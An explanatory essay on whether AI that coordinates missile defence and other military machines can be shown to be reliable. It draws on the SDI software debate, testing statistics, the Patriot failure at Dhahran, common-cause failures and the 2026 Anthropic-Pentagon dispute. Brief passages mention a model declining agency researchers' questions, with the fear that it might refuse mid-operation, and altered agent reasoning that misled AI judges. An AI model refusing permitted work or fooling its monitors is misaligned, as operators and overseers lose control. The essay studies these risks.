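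Success rates measured one step at a time can make a chain look more reliable than it is, because each test starts from correct inputs. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a review of open problems in the reliability of AI agents, describes this as the problem of compounding errors: a small mistake in an early step carries into later ones, and the user may not notice. For example, if the software wrongly joins a radar report and a camera report into one track, the AI may choose the best interceptor for an object that doesn't exist. Pan and colleagues describe a chain in which no part seems to fail. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

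Checking each step helps a great deal if there is time to repeat it. If a check catches nine of every ten errors and the AI then redoes the step, the step's reliability rises from 99 percent to about 99.9 percent, and the move succeeds 98 percent of the time instead of 82. But the check must bring in new information. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage that adds no new information reprocesses the same evidence and may lose details in the handoff. A second AI that reads the same radar track is therefore a weaker check than a second radar.

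### Rare targets

Nearly everything in a country's sky in peacetime is harmless, so most alarms from even a very good detector are false. A detector's sensitivity is the share of hostile objects it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless objects it does not flag.

Suppose the AI assesses 100,000 tracks a day and on average one is hostile. Its sensitivity is 99 percent and its specificity 99.9 percent. It will almost certainly flag the hostile track. It will also flag 0.1 percent of the 99,999 harmless ones, which is about 100. So only about one alarm in a hundred is right. If *b* is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

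share of alarms that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

For half of the alarms to be right, the AI could flag only about one harmless track in 100,000. For 99 percent of them to be right, it could flag only one in ten million. More radars make this harder, because they produce more harmless tracks.

In an attack the result is very different. If one track in ten is hostile, the same detector is right in 99 percent of its alarms. This gives some support to Guetlein's plan to automate more of Golden Dome as a threat accelerates. But jamming, debris and the defenders' own aircraft are likely to lower the detector's specificity just when the attack raises the base rate. The plan also requires somebody to know that an attack has begun, and in the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 the displays wrongly showed that one had.

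A second sensor can improve the trade between false alarms and misses. A designer with two sensors, each as good as the detector above, might require both to agree before the AI raises an alarm, or let either one raise it alone. If the sensors err independently, the results at a base rate of one in 100,000 are:

| Rule | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
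| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in a million | 91% |
| Either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.5% |

Requiring both sensors to agree doubles the misses and eliminates nearly all the false alarms. For orders to fire, that trade is usually worthwhile. When a mistaken shot is four times as harmful as a missed missile, the threshold for firing under the earlier formula is 0.8. The probability that the target is hostile is 0.01 after one sensor's alarm and 0.91 after both. For an order to take a closer look, the "either" rule makes more sense, since a wasted look does little harm. But if a flock of birds sets off both sensors in the same way, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

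### What tests of AI agents have found

How close current AI comes to these requirements depends on the kind of AI. The best recent measurements are of AI agents built on large language models. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer service requests to an airline. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions.

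They scored consistency by asking whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *q* of its runs at a task, the task scores

(2*q* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. The researchers averaged the scores over all tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

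The same agent can sound reliable or unreliable depending on which success rate is reported. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of independent runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 59 percent of the time. One success may be enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a commander needs every attempt to succeed because every order takes effect.

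The agents did better in other respects. They handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, and the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often. The models' stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rates. But on the general assistant tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A coordinating AI that passes doubtful cases to an operator would need that ability most. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Overall, 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

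The study has clear limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues state. It used two benchmarks, one of them very small, and one software setup for each. Another setup might have made the same models more reliable.

Evaluators also describe agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would then complete tasks of about three hours 80 percent of the time, and tasks of nine minutes 99 percent of the time. To fail only once in a million tasks, it would be limited to tasks of about a twentieth of a second. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that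 a commander who needs a failure rate of one in a million can learn little from a 50 percent horizon.

### From office tasks to missile defence

These findings don't carry over directly to a narrow military system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. An agent that books flights has to interpret free-form requests, while a program that pairs interceptors with missiles receives radar tracks in a fixed format, chooses from a short list of actions and can use physics to predict where a missile will go. If the program isn't given instructions in words, sensitivity to wording hardly matters.

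Narrow tools are also easier to trust because engineers can establish whether they work within their limits. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI that advises commanders, contrasts a tool that works out what a sniper could see from a given point with language models advertised as all-purpose assistants. Operators are likely to push the language models into tasks that nobody has tested.

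But the Princeton figures could also be too favourable for war, because the researchers excluded deliberate attacks and a military system has an enemy who tries to deceive it. Narrow systems also fail when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues describe a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston, but might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

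The figures therefore apply better to some designs than to others. They are poor evidence about a missile defence program with a few fixed functions, but much better evidence about systems such as Agent Network, the American programme whose AI agents offer options to commanders, although its agents work on different tasks. If a coordinating AI used a language model to interpret the situation and a conventional program to assign interceptors, the figures would apply only to the language model.

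### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly about the reliability of general-purpose models. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It later asked the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

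On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objects that today's most capable AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He adds that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

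Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied the same day that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He called its request to use the model for all lawful purposes simple common sense (The Hacker News, 2026). The same article quotes the department's stated policy of using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

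Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in a podcast interview that the dispute with Anthropic grew out of a debate about Golden Dome, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to make out the target. He considers an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space, against an attacking object. He also gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like these, but that he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

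Michael's missile example is strong, because even a mediocre detector should fire if most objects are hostile and a mistaken shot would hurt nobody. The laser is a harder case, because friendly helicopters and drones also fly near bases. His examples are also in some tension with Parnell's statement that the Pentagon doesn't want weapons without human involvement. Amodei's claim deserves some weight, since companies rarely announce that their product is unfit for a customer's purpose, and the Princeton findings suggest the same for ordinary tasks. But neither he nor Michael gave an error rate for any military task, and without one, nobody can use the formulas above to settle who is right about a particular weapon.

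The two sides also meant different things by "reliable". Amodei worried about an AI that attacks the wrong target. Michael said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would not back out halfway. Both are failures if a system is supposed to do what its commander properly requires, but better training and testing, which might reduce mistaken attacks, would not stop a supplier from withdrawing its product.

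After the talks broke down, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

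On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. The court relied on the government's evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the court found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court was not deciding whether Claude or any other model is accurate enough to control a weapon.

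The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on November 18.

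## What testing can and cannot show

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave an error rate for a military task, so anyone who wants one has to measure it. The obvious method is to run the AI on many cases, count the wrong orders and compare the count with a stated limit. This works well for routine orders but badly for orders in a large attack, because such attacks almost never happen and the acceptable error rates are so low. Computer scientists were arguing about this forty years ago, when the United States was planning SDI, its shield against Soviet missiles.

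### Parnas's argument

On June 28, 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for battle management in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. In eight essays submitted with his resignation and published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the SDI software.

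If a bridge bends slightly under ten tonnes and a little more under twenty, an engineer can predict how it will behave under fifteen, because small changes in load cause small changes in bending. Software is discontinuous, so a small change in input can produce a completely different output. For example, a program may follow 999 tracks correctly and crash at the thousandth because a programmer reserved space for only 999. Older digital devices had so few possible states that engineers could test them all. A large program has far too many, and it lacks the repeated parts that make computer hardware easier to check. A successful test is therefore strong evidence about the case tested but weak evidence about similar cases.

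Parnas's other premises concern missile defence itself. Designers have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, and the enemy can prove those assumptions wrong on the day of battle. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and nobody would have time to repair the program during one, although military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas recalls that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. An attacker could also disable parts of the network, so designers could not predict how much computing power would remain or whether the program would meet its deadlines.

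He concludes that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might still work perfectly, but the country would find that out only during the attack.

### The replies

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, answered critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in his *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. His example was AT&T's telephone switching program, which had close to 50 million lines. He also thought engineers had not fully explored mathematical methods and simulation, and he accused the critics of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to oppose SDI.

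The telephone network is a good answer to Anthony Ralston, another critic, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines, but a poor one to Parnas, whose argument did not depend mainly on length. Callers could redial when a call failed, and engineers could watch AT&T's program fail and repair it because it handled real calls every day. Engineers working on a missile defence cannot learn this way, because they have no daily attacks to observe.

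Danny Cohen, who chaired the group that Parnas had left, disagreed with him about the goal. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) reports that Cohen counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment, while Parnas took literally Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Cohen has a point, since a defence that stopped half of the warheads could save millions of people even if it were not fully trustworthy. But this applies only to failures that let missiles through. Software that shot at airliners, or started a battle after a false warning, could leave a country worse off than having no defence.

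A later essay in The New Atlantis, by a programmer with nearly fifty years' experience, attributes software bugs to the cost of removing them. Companies sell a word processor with bugs for $200 because few customers would pay $2,000 for one without them, but a government facing nuclear missiles would pay. The careful, expensive design of nuclear warheads suggests this is partly right. However, money buys a program that does what its designers specified, and they can't specify a response to a decoy they have never seen. The essay also assumes that software always gives the same output for the same input, but the Princeton tests described earlier found that AI agents often fail at a task they have already solved.

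Parnas's premises apply to today's coordinating AI to different degrees. Discontinuity is still a problem because the AI must choose between firing and holding fire, and a tiny change in the radar data can tip that choice, even though the calculations inside a neural network are mostly smooth. His other premises, like those behind a demand for no error, apply mainly to orders to fire or hold fire in a large, fast attack. His conclusion still holds for those orders. But a country can test patrols, supply runs and the tracking of civilian aircraft in peacetime as often as it likes.

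### How long a failure-free test has to be

Even a perfectly realistic test runs into a statistical limit. Suppose the AI gets a fraction *p* of its orders wrong, and testers give it *n* independent orders. The chance that it gets all of them right is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>

After a test without failures, the testers want to say that *p* is below some limit. With the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, an AI exactly at the limit must have only a 5 percent chance of passing. If *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> is 0.05, then *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so

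*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

At a million orders a day, the invented country would need tests of these lengths:

| Limit on wrong orders | Failure-free orders needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 days |
| 2.7 in ten billion (one expected in ten years) | 11 billion | 30 years |
| 2.8 in a trillion (99% chance of none in ten years) | 1.1 trillion | 3,000 years |

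To show that wrong orders occur at most once in ten years on average across its whole fleet, a country has to watch the fleet for 30 years and see none. An owner of one machine who also accepts one wrong order in ten years needs only 1.1 million orders without a failure, which 10,000 identical machines could supply in about a day. A large fleet therefore makes it easy to confirm an error rate that is acceptable for one machine, but not the much lower rate per order that the fleet needs.

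The estimate of 30 years is also optimistic. If the AI gives one wrong order during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p*, or 47 years. Someone also has to judge whether each of the 11 billion orders was right, and nobody may change the AI during the test, since the results would then be for a different program.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The previous section described an AI that makes no errors except on one day in 10,000, when it sends every machine a wrong order. Its average error rate is one in a million, so by the formula, three days without a failure would confirm that limit. But a three-day test would miss the bad day 99.97 percent of the time. The independent trials are days, not orders, so the test would have to last 30,000 days, or 82 years.

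### Attempts to get round the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They then examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models use a program's past failures to predict how reliable it will be after further repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third bug.

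The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but testers would have to confirm that they do. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate more than three hundredfold.

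Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion, based partly on test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to its next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and once engineers repair them, the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, with a probability that Adams puts at 5 to 50 percent.

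Littlewood and Strigini add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protection from an enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protection from a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. These two needs clearly conflict in an AI that coordinates military machines.

Statistical testing is still practical at the strictest Safety Integrity Level, which allows one failure in 10,000 demands, because demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. A system without statistical proof of its reliability may also still be safe. Strigini (2025) notes in a workshop talk that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe even though its reliability targets are extremely hard to demonstrate. He recommends making more modest claims and finding the evidence to support them.

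### What simulation and earlier evidence add

Simulation can supply the number of trials needed. If one simulated order takes a second of computing, 1,000 computers could simulate 11 billion orders in about four months. Cohen's group put much of its hope in simulation, and the SDI organisation set up a National Test Bed for it in 1988. Engineers could start with a fully simulated defence and replace parts with real hardware and software as they became available, which would reveal problems earlier.

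However, a simulator includes only the situations its builders thought of. Let *u* be the share of real orders that arise in situations missing from the simulator, and let *p*<sub>s</sub> be the error rate in the situations it includes. In the worst case, the AI gets every order in the missing situations wrong, so the real error rate *p* can be as high as

*p*<sub>s</sub> + *u*

Simulation is much better for finding faults than for proving that few remain. Suppose the AI makes no errors in simulation, but one real order in a million arises in a situation that the builders left out of the simulation. The country could still have one wrong order a day. To support the ten-year target, the builders would have to know that *u* is below 2.7 in ten billion, and they can't learn that by running more simulations.

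Earlier evidence, such as mathematical proofs about parts of the program or the record of a similar system, can shorten a test. Suppose this evidence makes engineers 90 percent sure that the AI practically never gives a certain kind of wrong order, and they assume that otherwise its error rate is exactly at the ten-year limit. Raising their confidence to 95 percent then takes seven and a half years of the fleet's work instead of 30. Engineers who started at 50 percent would need almost the full 30 years, so the shorter test is enough only if the 90 percent was justified. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but not strong enough for the most demanding targets.

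### The Patriot at Dhahran

Tests can miss a fault that appears only in conditions nobody tested, as happened with the American Patriot air defence system. Its designers assumed it would run for only a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army kept Patriots in Israel and Saudi Arabia running for days, and a timing error in the software grew for as long as the computer stayed on. The error had not appeared before because crews had restarted the computer every few hours.

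On February 25, 1991, a software error caused a Patriot to miss an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the software fix arrived the next day.

Ten thousand six-hour tests would not have included a run of several days. The case also qualifies Parnas's premise about repair, because engineers had time to fix the software during the war, though not during the Scud's flight.

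### Whether a defence can be both proven and adaptable

FAS concludes from such cases that a slight change in operating conditions can expose new software errors. From 2010, American policy called for missile defences that were both "proven", through extensive testing, and "adaptable" to unexpected threats. Because adapting a defence changes its operating conditions, FAS calls a proven and adaptable defence a contradiction in terms.

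Test ranges differ from battle in three ways. Real targets behave unexpectedly. Scuds broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, and the Patriot, which had hit six targets on a test range, missed in at least 28 of 29 attempts by one critical estimate. Test crews know to within a few hours when the target will come, while crews in a war may have to stay alert for weeks. Real skies also contain friendly aircraft, and in 2003 Patriots in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one.

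Test scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. When FAS published the article, the THAAD missile defence system had hit 11 of 11 test targets since 2005. By the same calculation as above, this record gives 95 percent confidence only that the system hits more than 76 percent of the time in conditions like those of the tests.

A test can still be good evidence after a small change, so "contradiction in terms" goes too far. Moving a battery along the coast changes less than connecting it to another country's radars. But engineers can't always tell which changes are small. In 2007 the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

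The argument is serious for Golden Dome, which is meant to let any sensor work with the best available weapon. Ten types of radar, eight types of interceptor and twelve command-and-control systems, for example, would make 960 combinations, and a successful test of one would be only partial evidence about the others.

### Assurance cases

The Patriot's tests before the Gulf War were real evidence, but they did not justify trusting its computer after it had been running for days. An assurance case explains in writing why test evidence supports the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them.

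In the invented country, an assurance case might look like this:

- **Claim:** In peacetime, at most one in a million of the AI's orders in region 12 will send an interceptor into the civilian air corridor.
- **Evidence:** The AI has given three million simulated orders without doing so, and has recommended orders to operators for a month with the same result.
- **Argument:** The simulated air traffic resembles the region's real traffic, the map of the corridor is current, and nobody has changed the AI since the test.

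If the aviation authority moves the corridor, the evidence stays the same but the argument fails. A critic can also challenge each statement separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the system has passed rigorous tests. People can still use the method to write a persuasive case for an unsafe system. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

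### Finding the dangers in one order

Engineers have to know what could go wrong before they can write such claims. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding dangerous orders as well as broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a civilian, and then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each order, they ask how it could lead to a loss, and then what could cause that.

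Take the order from the first section that sends interceptor drone 12 to engage track 4051. STPA considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Problem with the order | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not give it when it should | A cruise missile gets through while the AI waits for a sensor that the enemy has jammed | After a set time, the AI passes the decision to an operator |
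| The AI gives it when it should not | Track 4051 is a medical helicopter with broken identification equipment | A second type of sensor must confirm the target |
| The AI gives it too early, too late or out of sequence | The drone launches before any radar has orders to keep following the target | The AI assigns the radar first |
| The order stops too soon or stays in force too long | The software merges two tracks, and number 4051 now refers to another aircraft | The order expires after a few seconds unless the AI renews it |

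Each requirement can become a claim in an assurance case and be tested. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers could also use the diagram to decide where to insert deliberate faults. In the helicopter example, the drone flies well and the software does what its programmers intended, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would miss the danger. However, STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and analysts who use it find only the dangers they think of.

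### Why AI agents are harder to test

The main subject of Richard and colleagues' review is whether established tests work for AI agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the American and British militaries and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and compared the assumptions with seven properties of AI agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They conclude that AI agents weaken all eight of the assumptions they found:

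| Assumption behind the tests | How an AI agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves an attacking force unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins after the test |
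| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small variation in an early step changes all the later ones |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows and alters its behaviour, while its version number stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, perhaps because it has misread the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | One agent's supply plan and another's strike plan are each sound but assume different timetables |
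| A human operator can control the system | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can check them |

Test results can stop applying to an agent as its memory changes, without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent maintains the picture of a sea area, and a new officer takes over the watch. The agent passes on its sensor observations together with its own earlier guesses, and the officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour now depends on information it did not have during testing, but current practice would not require a new test because nobody has changed the software.

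For seven of the assumptions, all but the one about human operators, the review asks which claims testers could still support. It finds no basis in the public record for broad claims about a whole system, but four narrower kinds of claim remain possible if the methods for testing them mature:

- The agent is trustworthy in one limited role, under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan or step even when the final answer looks acceptable.
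- A separate check stops certain high-consequence actions that break a written rule.
- The agent's behaviour varies from run to run only within a measured range.

These claims are also hard to support. People can't read every step an agent takes, so testers sometimes use another AI as a judge. But in one study the review cites, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions, and the judges' false positives rose by up to 90 percent. An enemy who could influence that text could exploit the weakness.

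Richard and colleagues recommend continuing the tests after deployment. Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it a sample of the real inputs, and measure how far the system in use has drifted from it. Test evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The review has important limits, most of which it states. It covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, and did not test a military agent themselves. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the methods they discuss come from preprints and have not been tried in command and control.

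The review excludes narrow rule-based programs and conventional machine learning, so it applies to the Pentagon's Agent Network but not to a conventional program that assigns interceptors. The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. The review gives good reasons to ask how those tests would support claims about the system in use, but it doesn't show that Agent Network, or any other system, is unsafe.

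### What Golden Dome's tests have shown

Golden Dome's first two tests were meant to be the biggest ever held at their locations, according to Gibson, the programme's deputy head. DefenseScoop reports that he expects "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year, at the limits of the technology, "to learn where failure is".

Looking for failures is a sound use of testing, but it does not measure reliability. A test at the limits of the technology should produce some failures for engineers to learn from. To demonstrate reliability, they need many trials under conditions of actual use, with the rules and number of attempts fixed in advance. Officials have not published the number of attempts at White Sands, but even 60 successes in 60 engagements would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 20 fails under the conditions tested.

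The officials' statements show that software can link sensors to weapons, but not how often it chooses the wrong target, whether it would hold fire on a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment, or how it would handle decoys its designers had not seen.

Independent testers could help answer these questions, because they don't work for the programme's managers and have less reason to choose easy conditions. Hegseth has moved to limit the Pentagon office that does this work, so it is unclear how much of Golden Dome the office will still be able to test. If it can do less, Congress and the public will have to rely more on the programme's own account of its results.

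## Why machines under one AI fail together

When 10,000 machines take orders from the same AI, a fault that testing misses is in all of them. If this shared fault makes many machines fail together, engineers call the result a common-cause failure. Suppose every machine in the invented country discards orders that are more than a few seconds old, and the software gets the date wrong on February 29. When that day begins, all 10,000 machines start discarding new orders as too old.

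On February 29, machines in every region fail because they already have the same fault. In a spreading failure, one machine's breakdown causes others. For example, one radar breaks down, its neighbours take over its work, and the extra load makes them break down too. Xing and Lin describe the same process among AI agents, in which one agent's error passes to the agents that depend on it. Cutting the links between regions can stop a failure from spreading, but it would not prevent the February 29 failure.

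Machines fail at the same moment only if they also share a trigger. The computers of six F-22s crashed together at the International Date Line because the aircraft were flying together. The Patriot batteries in the Gulf War also shared a timing error, but it grew the longer each computer ran without a restart, so batteries started at different times would have reached the danger point at different times. A coordinating AI makes simultaneous failure more likely because it can give every machine the same clock, map and picture of the sky.

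Designers tend to overlook the shared parts that almost never fail. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) gives the example of computer clocks, which fail once or twice a decade. Programmers therefore don't build backups for them, and a clock failure can damage power grids, medical equipment and bank accounts. Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, argues that automation can make failures rarer but far more serious. Google found a similar problem in its own very reliable services and began deliberately causing errors in them so that its design teams would prepare for real ones.

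### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose each of the 10,000 machines is out of action one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Ten machines are out on an average day, and more than twenty are out on only about one day in 600. A reserve of thirty machines would run short less than once in 30,000 years.

Now suppose the machines never fail separately, but a shared fault puts all of them out of action one day in 1,000. The average is still ten machines a day. The chance of at least one such day in a year is

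1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup> = 0.31

The thirty reserve machines don't help if they take orders from the same AI, because they have the same fault.

An official could correctly report of either fleet that 99.9 percent of its machines are available on an average day. Records from a single year could even make the fleet with the shared fault look more reliable, since it has a 69 percent chance of having no failures that year.

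In air defence, harm rises faster than the number of machines out of action, because losing ten leaves a few weak spots and losing 10,000 leaves no defence at all. For supply trucks, which can deliver a day late, harm may be roughly proportional to the number out of action, so the two fleets would be about equally bad.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much shared faults weaken a set of backups. Let *Q* be the probability that one backup fails when someone needs it, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures whose cause disables all the backups at once. For two backups,

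probability that both fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that the backups fail separately at the same time. Suppose a region has backup control centres that each fail once in 10,000 times:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two backups both fail | Three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
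| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If 5 percent of failures have a common cause (β = 0.05), the two centres fail together 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third centre makes almost no difference, because whatever disables the first two disables it as well. The region would gain more by lowering β, for example by giving each centre its own power supply.

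If both centres run the same AI on the same data, the backup will usually repeat the AI's wrong orders, so β for these errors is close to one, and a separate power supply doesn't lower it. β may be somewhat lower for AI agents, because their answers vary from run to run.

The model is a simplification, because real causes often disable some backups and spare others. β is also hard to measure when failures are rare, since even a 100-year test can miss joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the arguments for independent failures that don't rely on testing are too weak to justify assuming independence.

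### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Having separate people write the same program should lower β for software, as long as they make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defence that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work among themselves. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

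The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

The published counts also give a rough estimate of β. An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, or about 2 percent of the inputs on which one version failed. Joint failures were still about 35 times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

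Several of the shared mistakes were subtle. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

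Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the technique of running several versions together, disputed the experiment, as did some of his former students. They objected that the students in the experiment had not followed a strict development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety among the versions. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

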